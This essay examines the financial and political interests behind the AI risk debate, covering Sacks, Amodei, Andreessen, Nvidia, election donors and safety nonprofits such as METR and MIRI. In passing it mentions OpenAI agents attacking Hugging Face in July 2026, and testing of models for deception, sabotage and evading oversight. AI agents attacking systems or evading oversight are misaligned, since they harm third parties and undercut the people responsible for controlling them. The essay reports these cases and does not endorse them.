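Sacks answered the second essay on the day it appeared, with his argument about fixed costs. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that big labs can absorb these costs, "especially when their product is a single model family", whereas businesses that use many small custom models cannot. This would be a strong objection to a law that covered every model. But Amodei's principles concern frontier models, so the strength of the objection depends on where Congress sets the threshold,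 and the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's own draft gave Sacks reason to be suspicious.

Sacks would let people sue AI companies for the harm their products cause. Two advantages of liability are that nobody has to predict which models are dangerous and that a startup that harms no one pays little. Europe has chosen a version of this approach, with strict liability for software from 9 December 2026, so an injured person will not have to prove that the company was careless.

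But liability works badly for catastrophes. A startup with $20 million in assets that causes $1 billion of damage can pay only 2% of it, so it has little financial reason to worry about the other 98%. Its investors lose at most what they put in. Even a company worth $1.5 trillion could not compensate the victims of a global disaster, and after an extinction no one would be left to sue. Liability therefore costs small companies and their investors the least relative to the harm they might do. Sacks is a venture investor, so his proposal fits his interests about as well as Amodei's fits Anthropic's.

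Sacks has also questioned Anthropic's motives in ways that are harder to check. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he suggested Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated". Even if true, this would not help Congress decide where to set a threshold.

### Karpf's criticism and Anthropic's answers

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks the first essay serves Anthropic, but he wants more government. He studies technology and politics and has spent years analyzing manifestos by technology executives. He believes Amodei means what he writes, but complains that the proposals all help Anthropic and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public.

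Karpf's best argument concerns the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have the power of the state behind them. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators, and how much. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who has the same skills as the staff and works beside them for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job there, and until then may hesitate to annoy a future employer. If the evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from people who have invested in Anthropic. Karpf thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

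He is also sceptical of METR, the nonprofit evaluator that Amodei names as an example, and quotes a critic who says that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Sacks had questioned METR's independence a few days earlier.

In the first essay, Amodei mentions accusations of regulatory capture only as something Anthropic has put up with for supporting regulation. He answers them more fully in the second part, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects could endanger the public. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

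The second essay partly answers both Karpf and the critics of the leaked bill. Anthropic's October draft let evaluators certify themselves and required officials to petition a court to block a model. In November Amodei proposed that the government license evaluators, and he asked for officials to have the power to block training as well, subject to a defined administrative process. But an essay commits the company to much less than the text of a bill, and Anthropic's next draft will be better evidence of what it wants.

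The assumption that careful companies can make the danger very small has survived every version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this and hardly argues for it. Anthropic depends on this assumption more than any other, because if it is false, the right policy is to stop development, which would leave Anthropic without a business.

### Lobbying for weaker rules

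The labs have often lobbied against the kind of rules they are thought to want. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. The following month *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to soften its AI Act, arguing that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself. Some of the changes OpenAI proposed ended up in the text. Later that year the French lab Mistral, then a few months old, argued against binding rules for general-purpose models, and the French, German and Italian governments adopted much the same position.

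A large incumbent and a new startup therefore pushed the same law in the same direction. If OpenAI had been trying to raise Mistral's costs, it should have welcomed the strict version.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture. The experts mainly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems politicians discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten mentioned academic capture, for example through research funding.

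This is much closer to Gebru's idea of capture than to Sacks's. But the study records what 17 people believed, and people who study AI policy may be quicker to notice missing rules than excessive ones. The study also predates Amodei's essays and the leaked bill.

Lobbying by the big labs suggests that they mostly want one national set of rules, light enough to accept and close to what they already do. Such rules might still disadvantage newcomers, but none of the labs has campaigned consistently for heavy ones. Anthropic now comes closest, but even its draft bill was weaker than the main alternative in Congress.

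### Developers of downloadable models

The way companies distribute their models explains more of this dispute than their size does. Anthropic keeps its models on its own servers, so it can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw a model. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, can do none of this once people have downloaded them.

A closed lab can comply with a rule that developers must prevent misuse by adding staff and software, but an open lab may be unable to comply at all. A revenue threshold doesn't solve this problem. Meta was far richer than Anthropic in 2024 and could easily have paid for audits, yet it opposed SB 1047 and Anthropic did not. In July 2025 Meta also refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it.

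Investors in startups tend to side with developers of open models because free models save money for the startups they fund. Closed labs lose customers to free models, so they gain commercially if legislators decide that downloadable models are too dangerous to publish.

The danger may still be real. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models, because people can download them and strip out their safeguards. A law that exempted small models would please Sacks but miss some of the models that are hardest to withdraw once released.

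## Venture investors: holdings, beliefs and election spending

Venture investors spread other people's money over dozens of companies, so bad news about a single lab matters less to them than to its employees, who usually have most of their wealth in that one company. Investors have more to fear from anything that slows the whole industry or makes it expensive to enter.

### How a venture fund makes money

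A venture firm raises a fund from university endowments, pension schemes and rich families, buys shares in young companies, and tries to return the money within about ten years. It usually takes a management fee of about 2% of the fund each year, plus 20% of any profit.

Most startups that a venture fund backs fail or return little, so a few very large winners have to cover the losses. For example, a $1 billion fund might put $20 million into each of 50 startups. If 30 returned nothing, 15 returned what the fund paid, four returned five times as much and one returned 100 times as much, the fund would end with $2.7 billion. The firm's 20% share of the profit would be $340 million. Without the biggest winner, the fund would end with $700 million and the firm would earn only its fees.

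Nobody can predict which startup will be the big winner, so venture investors want to hold many and want each to be cheap to start. A law that cost every AI company $5 million a year would use up a quarter of a $20 million investment annually. Investors also care a great deal about how large the winner can grow. If regulation halved the value of the best company, the firm's share of the profit would fall from $340 million to $140 million. If five of the startups that broke even failed instead, it would fall only to $320 million.

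The timing of returns also matters, because the fund has to give the money back. An investment that grows tenfold earns 58% a year if it takes five years and 33% if it takes eight. Investors could therefore oppose a three-year pause even if they expected their companies to eventually be worth just as much.

A venture fund's management fee depends on the fund's size, not its results. But to raise a large fund, the partners must persuade endowments that AI will be very profitable and that governments will allow it to be. Optimism about AI is part of their sales pitch, and critics say the labs use fear in the same way.

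### Which warnings threaten those returns

Regulation is a greater threat than extinction to a venture fund, as it is to Anthropic's shareholders. Voters and legislators might demand different things depending on which warning they believe.

| If people believe that | They may demand | A fund with many small startups | A fund with shares in a closed lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could soon escape human control | A pause, or licences for new models | Loses, because its startups wait longer for better models | Loses more, because the lab can't sell its best work |
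| Downloadable models are too dangerous to publish | Limits on releasing weights | Loses a free supply of models | Gains, because its lab has fewer competitors |
| AI makes hacking easy | Better defences | Gains if it owns security startups | Gains some customers but risks lawsuits |
| Chatbots discriminate or harm children | Rules and lawsuits for each product | Loses, because every startup needs lawyers | Loses less, because the lab already has them |

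An investor who has never thought about extinction therefore still has a reason to hope that other people don't fear it.

### Andreessen's firm and his essays

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia as major players in AI investment. Andreessen Horowitz announced in January 2026 that it had raised about $15 billion, including $1.7 billion each for infrastructure and applications, which now mostly means AI. At the usual 2%, the fees on $15 billion would be $300 million a year. The firm often speaks for startups against the big labs, but it owns shares in both, having invested in OpenAI, xAI and Mistral as well as many smaller companies that build on other companies' models.

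In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", Marc Andreessen argued that the fear of AI killing everyone is a category error. AI is mathematics and code that people build and control, he wrote, and evolution did not shape it to fight for survival, so it has no wish to kill anyone. He also complained that believers in catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis. He concluded that large labs and startups should build AI as fast as they can, that free models should spread without restriction, and that America should make sure China doesn't dominate the technology.

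The category-error argument is weak because software can do harm without wanting anything. A chess program can beat a person without wanting to win in any human sense. Safety researchers mostly fear software that is very good at pursuing a badly chosen target, and such software needs no survival instinct. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026 doesn't make extinction likely, but it shows that software with no evolutionary history can do harm nobody asked for.

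His demand for a test was fairer, especially in 2023, when there was little to test. Researchers now test whether models deceive, sabotage or evade oversight. These tests can show that a particular model misbehaves, but they still can't show how a superintelligence would behave.

"The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which followed in October 2023, is closer to a statement of beliefs. Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would cost lives, and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented is "a form of murder". He listed existential risk, tech ethics and the precautionary principle among the ideas he considers enemies of progress.

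This argument about lives works only if the risk is tiny or a delay would not reduce it. Suppose a year's delay costs a million lives through slower medical progress. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points. Even if AI could prevent all of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, the threshold would be 0.75 points. So someone with a p(doom) of 10% who thinks a pause would help can accept Andreessen's claims about medicine and still want the pause.

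Andreessen also wrote in the 2023 essay that AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers", and that readers should treat their statements accordingly. By the same reasoning, readers should discount Andreessen's optimism, since he stands to make more money from AI than the safety experts do from warning about it.

### Whether the belief came before the bets

Investors can reasonably reply that their beliefs came before their investments. Andreessen co-wrote one of the first popular web browsers as a student in 1993, sixteen years before he co-founded his firm, and he has been enthusiastic about new technology for most of his career. Venture investing generally attracts people who expect technology to go well. If that is the whole explanation, his holdings are a result of his beliefs and not a cause of them.

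Andreessen's general optimism about technology probably doesn't fully explain his much more specific claim that AI won't kill everyone. He published that claim three months after his firm led a $150 million investment in Character.AI, a chatbot company. He may have held the view long before, but his record of optimism doesn't show that he did. The transcript of Amodei's 2013 conversation about superintelligence is better evidence of an early belief, because it concerns the same danger Amodei warns about now.

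An investor whose beliefs about AI came before his investments can still fall into motivated reasoning later. He has promised his backers a return over ten years, and if he decided in the third year that half the portfolio might endanger humanity, it would be awkward to tell them.

### David Sacks's holdings and waivers

David Sacks, co-founder of the venture firm Craft Ventures, kept working there while serving as President Trump's AI and crypto adviser. The White House appointed him as an unpaid special government employee, a category for temporary advisers who may keep private jobs. By July 2026 he had left that post and was co-chairing the president's science and technology council, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the Revolving Door Project, which clearly dislikes him. The council gives advice and cannot make rules.

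American officials generally need a waiver to work on matters that affect their own investments. Sacks received two in the first half of 2025, one for crypto and one for AI. The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) reports that, according to the waivers, he had sold or was selling most of his crypto and AI assets, and the rest were "not so substantial" as to influence his work.

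The newspaper's reporters counted 708 technology investments in David Sacks's disclosures and classed 449 of them as AI companies that could benefit from policies he supported, as TechCrunch's *New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role* recounts. His public filings did not give the value of the investments he had kept or the dates he sold the rest. Kathleen Clark, who teaches government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers" that lacked a rigorous, objective analysis (Michigan Public (2025)). In September 2025 the Office of Senator Warren (2025) published a letter asking Sacks how many days he had worked, because special government employees may serve only 130 days a year.

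The New York Times concluded that Sacks had positioned himself to benefit personally. Sacks denied this (Fortune, 2025), and his spokeswoman said the job had cost him money. She may be right, because he sold his shares in Amazon, Meta and xAI, and xAI's valuation rose steeply over the following year.

The count of 449 companies doesn't show how much money Sacks could make, and it treats a small stake in a company that uses some AI the same as a large stake in a lab. The kind of company is more useful for predicting his views. Craft mainly backs young software businesses, such as Replit, which sells an AI coding tool and has relied on Anthropic's models. Such businesses benefit from cheap access to the best models and few fixed costs, and Sacks argues for both. His views therefore fit his remaining investments very well, but a lifelong distrust of regulators could also explain both his views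 and his choice of companies.

### Nvidia's interest as a supplier

Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI labs use to train and run their models, and around 90% of its revenue comes from data centres. Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive, owns about 3.5% of the company, so he loses roughly $3.5 billion when Nvidia's market value falls by $100 billion.

In a podcast interview in January 2026, Huang complained that well-respected people had done a lot of damage by spreading a "doomer" story about the end of the world. He thought this story scared people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. He also said that AI companies have an obvious conflict of interest and so should not ask governments for more regulation.

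Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also has a financial stake, but it differs from a lab's. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every lab, so it gains little from a rule that favours one over another. It loses from almost anything that reduces total computing, such as a pause in training, a local ban on data centres or a limit on exports to China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter export controls, and Huang said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI.

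Nvidia nevertheless committed $10 billion to Anthropic late that year, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). That is less than three weeks of Nvidia's revenue, and Nvidia would lose far more from a law that cut chip sales, so the investment is not a strong reason for it to be polite about Amodei's views.

Some safety rules would help Nvidia. If a law required labs to monitor every powerful model with a second model, the labs would have to buy more chips. Huang's claim that safety needs investment is partly true, because testing and monitoring take a lot of computing, but that isn't a reason to invest equally in making models more capable.

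### Investors who own the labs that warn

Amazon and Google together held about $316 billion of Anthropic the day after its flotation, more than twice what its seven founders held, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Amazon began investing in 2023 and initially put in about $8 billion. Nolan reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holdings in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic has also promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade. Google's contract limits it to owning 15% of Anthropic, and in April 2026 it said it would invest up to $40 billion more.

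A pause would lower the value of both companies' shares in Anthropic and reduce their sales of computing power. A law that Anthropic could satisfy more easily than its competitors would raise the value of those shares, but Google owns one of those competitors.

More than 400 venture investors have backed Anthropic. None owns over 5%, and the founders control most of the votes, so an investor who dislikes Amodei's warnings can do little except complain or sell. Their returns have given few of them reason to do either. Iconiq has invested more than $6 billion since 2025 and now has a stake worth over $26 billion. Sound Ventures, which the actor Ashton Kutcher co-founded, turned $435 million into about $7 billion. If it takes the usual 20% of profits, its partners would earn about $1.3 billion from the investment.

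Nobody knows whether the warnings have made Anthropic more or less valuable, so an investor who wanted to protect his stake wouldn't know whether to repeat them. He would have clearer views about remedies, and would readily accept rules that Anthropic already follows but strongly oppose a long pause.

Many venture firms own shares in both AI labs and startups that AI rules would burden. A fund might hold $500 million in a lab and $300 million in startups. A law that raised the lab's value by 4% and lowered the startups' by 10% would earn the fund $20 million and cost it $30 million, so the fund would have a financial interest in opposing it. If the lab's value then tripled to $1.5 billion, the same law would earn the fund $60 million and cost it $30 million. The fund would now have a financial interest in supporting the law, even though nobody there had learned anything new about the dangers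 of AI.

Some investors also fund companies that work on AI safety. Sequoia, which owns shares in Anthropic, co-led an $80 million investment in Irregular, a company that tests how models could be misused in cyberattacks. Menlo Ventures, another Anthropic investor, led a $50 million round for Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models. Even Andreessen Horowitz has backed Safe Superintelligence, a lab that a former OpenAI chief scientist founded to build superintelligence safely.

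Companies that sell AI testing do best when people are moderately worried. Customers must be worried enough to pay for testing, but if people were so worried that governments stopped the labs from building new models, there would be much less to test.

### Election donors and their aims

Political donations show what investors want more concretely than essays do. According to Campaign Legal Center, AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million by September 2026 to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which don't have to name their donors.

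The largest network is Leading the Future, which supports light regulation and one national framework that overrides state laws. Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded a venture firm together, gave it $25 million each, half in August 2025 and half in February 2026. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million between them. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a tracker run by the writer Molly White, puts the network's reported fundraising at $80.8 million, so these four people supplied more than 90% of it.

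Leading the Future claimed a much larger total of over $140 million, including affiliated groups (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). Outsiders can't check that figure because an affiliated nonprofit doesn't have to disclose its donors.

Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to the group's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, in February 2026 and announced another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026). Both gifts came on the condition that the money not be used to influence any candidate's election. In February, Anthropic said the policies it was funding were not for its own benefit because they would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself (Anthropic, 2026).

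The condition may matter less than it seems. If a group already planned to spend $20 million of its own on public education, a $20 million gift for education frees that money for campaigns. The gift leaves campaign spending unchanged only if it pays for education the group would not otherwise have funded. Still, Public First Action does not depend on Anthropic alone. It said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, of which Anthropic had given only the first $20 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours regulation (Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026)).

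Meta concentrated on state legislatures. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* describes four super PACs, including one for each party, that began spending in Illinois and in Texas, where Meta is building three data centres. A Meta vice-president told Quartz that a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" threatened investment. In October 2026 Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million (Anastasakos, 2026, *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*).

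### The Bores race and the midterms

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that they spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing him. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Chenoweth (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that three AI-focused groups spent nearly $19 million supporting him.

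Bores lost in June even though far more AI money was spent for him than against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had the retiring congressman's support and had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore kept one advocate of regulation out of Congress but did not get an opponent of it elected. The result may still discourage other legislators from writing AI laws, since few can count on $19 million of help.

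Many of the network's advertisements had little to do with AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. The network's Democratic arm praised a candidate in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", while another of the network's advertisements praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Donors who pay for both messages presumably care much more about AI law than about who runs the country. The advertisements' lack of focus on AI also suggests that the donors doubted voters would like their views on it.

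The November results gave them good reason for doubt. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

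Public First also had mixed results. It spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost, and $960,000 in a primary on an Alabama Republican who later lost the general election (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*).

Overall win rates are misleading because super PACs often give small sums to candidates who are certain to win. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake, which was the model for Leading the Future, boasted of winning about 92% of its races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favourite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A donor may still think the safe races are worth the money, because the winners will remember who helped them.

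The midterm results also do not measure how worried voters are about human extinction from AI. Data centres bother people who live near them whether or not superintelligence is possible, and Democrats did well in many races where AI hardly came up.

### What the spending shows about beliefs

The donations are good evidence of which laws the donors want, but not of how dangerous any of them thinks AI is. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans are willing to spend a lot to keep AI regulation light and national, and Anthropic is willing to spend money to make it stricter.

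Andreessen thinks the fear of extinction from AI is a category error. Brockman is president of OpenAI, whose chief executive signed a 2023 statement comparing that risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Both men funded the same network in similar amounts. Someone who thinks AI is harmless would want to override state laws, but so might someone who fears AI and thinks 50 state legislatures are the wrong bodies to regulate it.

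The sums are also too small to show how strongly the donors hold their views. Anthropic's $40 million is about five hours of its revenue, and Amodei's $1 million is about 0.005% of his stake in the company. Andreessen and Horowitz gave proportionally more, but they could plausibly profit from it. If their firm takes 20% of gains, they and their partners would recover $50 million once friendlier laws added $250 million to the value of its investments. That $250 million is less than 2% of the $15 billion the firm raised in January.

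## Safety nonprofits: donations, access to labs and careers

Safety nonprofits have their own stakes in the AI risk debate, though people often treat them as disinterested because they don't sell AI. They have to pay their staff, and some also need things that only labs or governments can provide, such as access to an unreleased model. A donor who gives because she fears extinction will probably stop if the charity persuades her that there is little to fear. A lab that gives evaluators access can withdraw it if they embarrass the lab.

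### What the groups live on

| Group | Main work | Scale | Main income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Argues for halting work on superintelligence | Spent $7.7 million in 2025 | Investments, donations, grants and book sales |
| Future of Life Institute | Campaigns, and funds other charities | Spent $46.2 million in 2025 | One foundation |
| Center for AI Safety | Research and advocacy | About $9 million in general grants from one funder in 2022 and 2023 | Large grants |
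| METR | Tests what AI systems can do and whether developers can control them | Raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026 | Donations, plus a small EU contract |
| Apollo Research | Tests models for deception | A few million dollars in early grants | Grants |
| PauseAI | Organises protests | Probably well under $1 million a year at first | Small donations and volunteers' time |

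These figures mix spending, grants and pledges, so they give only a rough idea of size.

MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, spent $3.1 million more than it took in during 2025, according to its *Financial Statements*. It received $1.8 million from investments, $1.5 million from contributions and about $378,000 from book sales and royalties. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) describes its first fundraiser in six years, which brought in $3.4 million from about 350 donors and a matching fund. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, then gave $10 million, about three times the fundraiser's total.

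The Future of Life Institute depends even more on one source. Its *Financial Statements* attribute 99% of its 2025 income to a single donor, evidently the Lightcone Foundation, which gave it $45.2 million. The institute's executive director sits on that foundation's board. The institute did no fundraising that year, so it had no immediate need to alarm the public to raise money. It still spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications, more than it spent on payroll.

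### Why a small danger would be bad for fundraising

Suppose a charity spends $8 million a year, MIRI's (2025) median projection for its 2026 budget, and removes one hundred-thousandth of the risk that AI kills all 8 billion people. If that risk is 20%, the charity saves 16,000 lives in expectation, at $500 each. If it is 0.02%, the charity saves 16 lives at $500,000 each. Charities that distribute malaria nets save a life for roughly $5,000, so a donor who counts only people alive today should switch to nets if she puts the risk below 2%.

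A safety charity benefits most from telling donors that the danger is large and that donations can still reduce it, because a danger nobody could reduce would be as bad for fundraising as no danger. The labs' own disclosures are useful fundraising material. For example, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, tells donors that the risks are "no longer hypothetical" and points out that an Anthropic model can break into computer networks.

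MIRI's history is some evidence that it didn't adopt its views to raise money. When Yudkowsky called for a shutdown in 2023, MIRI was spending large gifts from 2020 and 2021. It received only $174,000 in contributions in 2024. In January of that year, it told supporters that its kind of research was very unlikely to succeed in time, an admission that could put off donors. It cut research spending from $3.2 million in 2024 to $1.8 million in 2025, and raised outreach spending from $1.8 million to $3.8 million. However, public warnings depend on alarm more than mathematical research does, so MIRI may now find it harder to change its views.

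Donors don't always reward the most alarming message. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress to license advanced AI, ran out of money in 2025, and its director complained that large funders preferred research to lobbying. METR's *Why donate?* advertises a result that made AI look less capable than people thought. METR (2025) found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools were speeding them up. METR's donors are paying for accurate measurements, so a surprising result can help it raise money whether it makes AI look more or less capable.

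### What evaluators need from labs

Money is probably not METR's main constraint. Its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of donors, and the August 2026 entry in its *Updates* reports $71 million in funding. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), METR had 35 staff that month and offered salaries of up to $503,000. Even if everyone earned the maximum, $71 million would cover their salaries for four years. Beth Barnes, who founded METR after leaving OpenAI, said it could raise the money it needed but could not find enough qualified people.

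METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs, though it uses a significant amount of free computing on the labs' models. Under this policy, a lab can't threaten to withhold a fee, but it can still withhold access to its unreleased models, which METR can't buy.

METR's position has improved since its first tests of GPT-4 and Claude. It later described those tests as informal pilots under confidentiality agreements, which gave it no right to share its findings with outsiders. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and those models' unedited written reasoning. The companies had no right to approve the final publication.

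METR openly described the concessions it made to companies. A company could leave the project silently at any point before it approved the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a company missing from the report refused, dropped out or was never asked. The worst results could therefore be missing, as with publication bias in drug trials. METR also let companies remove private details and set itself a fairly high bar for objecting to the removals. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It explained that its work depends on "maintaining strong working relationships with companies".

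Access also limits what METR's staff can say elsewhere. METR (2026) describes a confidentiality policy that bars them from using non-public information to comment on labs. The policy treats even confirming that METR lacks access to something as a possible accidental disclosure. Silence from a METR employee is therefore very weak evidence that they have found nothing alarming, though the same silence from a campaigner might suggest it.

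METR has nonetheless criticised labs in public. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from AI that automates AI research, and wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). It objected, for example, that a staff survey Anthropic had cited was too small and too crudely worded to show much about the risk. That November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding apparently came from METR, which lists an assessment of that subject on its home page. The report embarrassed Dario Amodei, who was asking the industry to slow down. But Anthropic has invited more outside scrutiny than most labs, so these cases don't show what METR would do if a less welcoming lab threatened to end its access.

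### Evaluators inside the labs

In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier lab to admit such evaluators, and notes that a White House accord has also encouraged the practice.

Evaluators would gain a great deal if labs had to admit them. Five labs admitting ten evaluators each would need 50, which is more than METR's entire staff in August. METR therefore has a professional stake in the beliefs that AI is dangerous enough to need inspectors and that inspection works. A permanent ban on advanced AI, or general agreement that AI is harmless, would leave it with much less to inspect.

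Such a law could also make evaluators more independent, but only if someone other than the lab chose them. A lab could then no longer deny evaluators access for criticizing it. If the lab still chose, METR would have to compete with more agreeable evaluators.

Donors also value access to labs. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR tells them about its "unprecedented access" to models and information. If a lab ended that access, METR could lose donations as well as data.

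### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, did not at first disclose that a lab had funded one of its AI tests. In November 2024 it launched FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the problems only after this announcement.

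OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems said they hadn't known OpenAI was involved. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the arrangement earlier, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

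Nobody showed that OpenAI cheated or that Epoch favoured it. Epoch tested the public version of o3 the following April and reported a score of about 10%. OpenAI's higher score came from a different version of the model, run with more computing power and on a partly different set of problems. But for several weeks after the benchmark launched, outsiders judging it did not know that OpenAI had paid for it.

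Epoch has less need of such contracts now. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone.

### What nonprofit staff give up

METR has offered researchers $250,000 to $450,000 a year. Barnes writes that METR has to compete directly with the labs for people who understand current safety research. Lab salaries for similar skills overlap with METR's range, but labs add stock. Compared with an OpenAI employee who earns a $450,000 salary and the average 2025 stock award of $1.5 million, a METR researcher on the same salary earns 77% less. Over four years the difference is $6 million, before any change in the share price. The gap for a typical researcher is probably smaller, since most awards are likely to be below the average.

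Campaigning groups generally pay less. MIRI's entire salary bill for 2025 was $3.9 million, about what two such OpenAI employees would receive. Their leaders can still be well paid. The Future of Life Institute, for example, paid one board member $470,826 through its payroll for various services.

A researcher who turned down a job at an AI lab is probably not warning about AI for the money. Sceptics reply that she might be doing it for status or a sense of purpose. People do accept less money for things they enjoy, without having to believe that the world is in danger. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), by the economist Scott Stern, compared job offers made to the same biologists and found that employers who let them publish their research offered substantially less.

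The objection that she gains status is reasonable, though a safety researcher can get plenty of it at Anthropic along with the stock. The objection that she gains a sense of purpose is weaker. Her work feels important only if she believes the danger is real, so her enjoyment of it is evidence that she is sincere. Giving up $6 million to work on the problem is also good evidence that she believes what she says, but it gives her a motive to keep believing it, because it would be painful to conclude that the problem is small.

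The $6 million also gives her a reason to be polite to the labs. Suppose she thinks she has a 20% chance of later getting a lab job that would pay her an extra $6 million. That chance is worth $1.2 million to her, so a public attack that halved it would cost her $600,000, more than a year's pay. Moves from nonprofits to labs are common enough for this to matter. Evan Hubinger, for example, worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic. Like a lab employee, she risks less by warning about the whole industry than by criticising a particular lab.

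### OpenAI's subpoenas

Criticising a lab can also expose an organisation to legal demands. In 2025, while defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute, Encode and a tiny watchdog called the Midas Project. It asked about their funding and any links to Musk. Encode's Nathan Calvin said a sheriff's deputy had served him at home, and that OpenAI also wanted his private messages about SB 53, the California AI law that Encode was supporting.

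OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and that it was reasonable to ask who was paying for it. His reply explains the questions about Musk better than those about SB 53. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that the episode "doesn't seem great" and thought he might be risking his career by saying so.

Legal bills hurt a small charity much more than a company of OpenAI's size. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said insurers had refused to cover his group because of the dispute. But the subpoenas also brought the critics a lot of sympathetic publicity, which helps a campaign. An evaluator that needed access to OpenAI's models would have gained much less from a public fight.

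### Campaigners, evaluators and policy groups

PauseAI has no access to AI labs to lose and depends on volunteers willing to protest in their free time, so it has a strong incentive to make the danger sound urgent. MIRI and the Future of Life Institute have secure funding for now, but they too would lose their main purpose if the danger were small.

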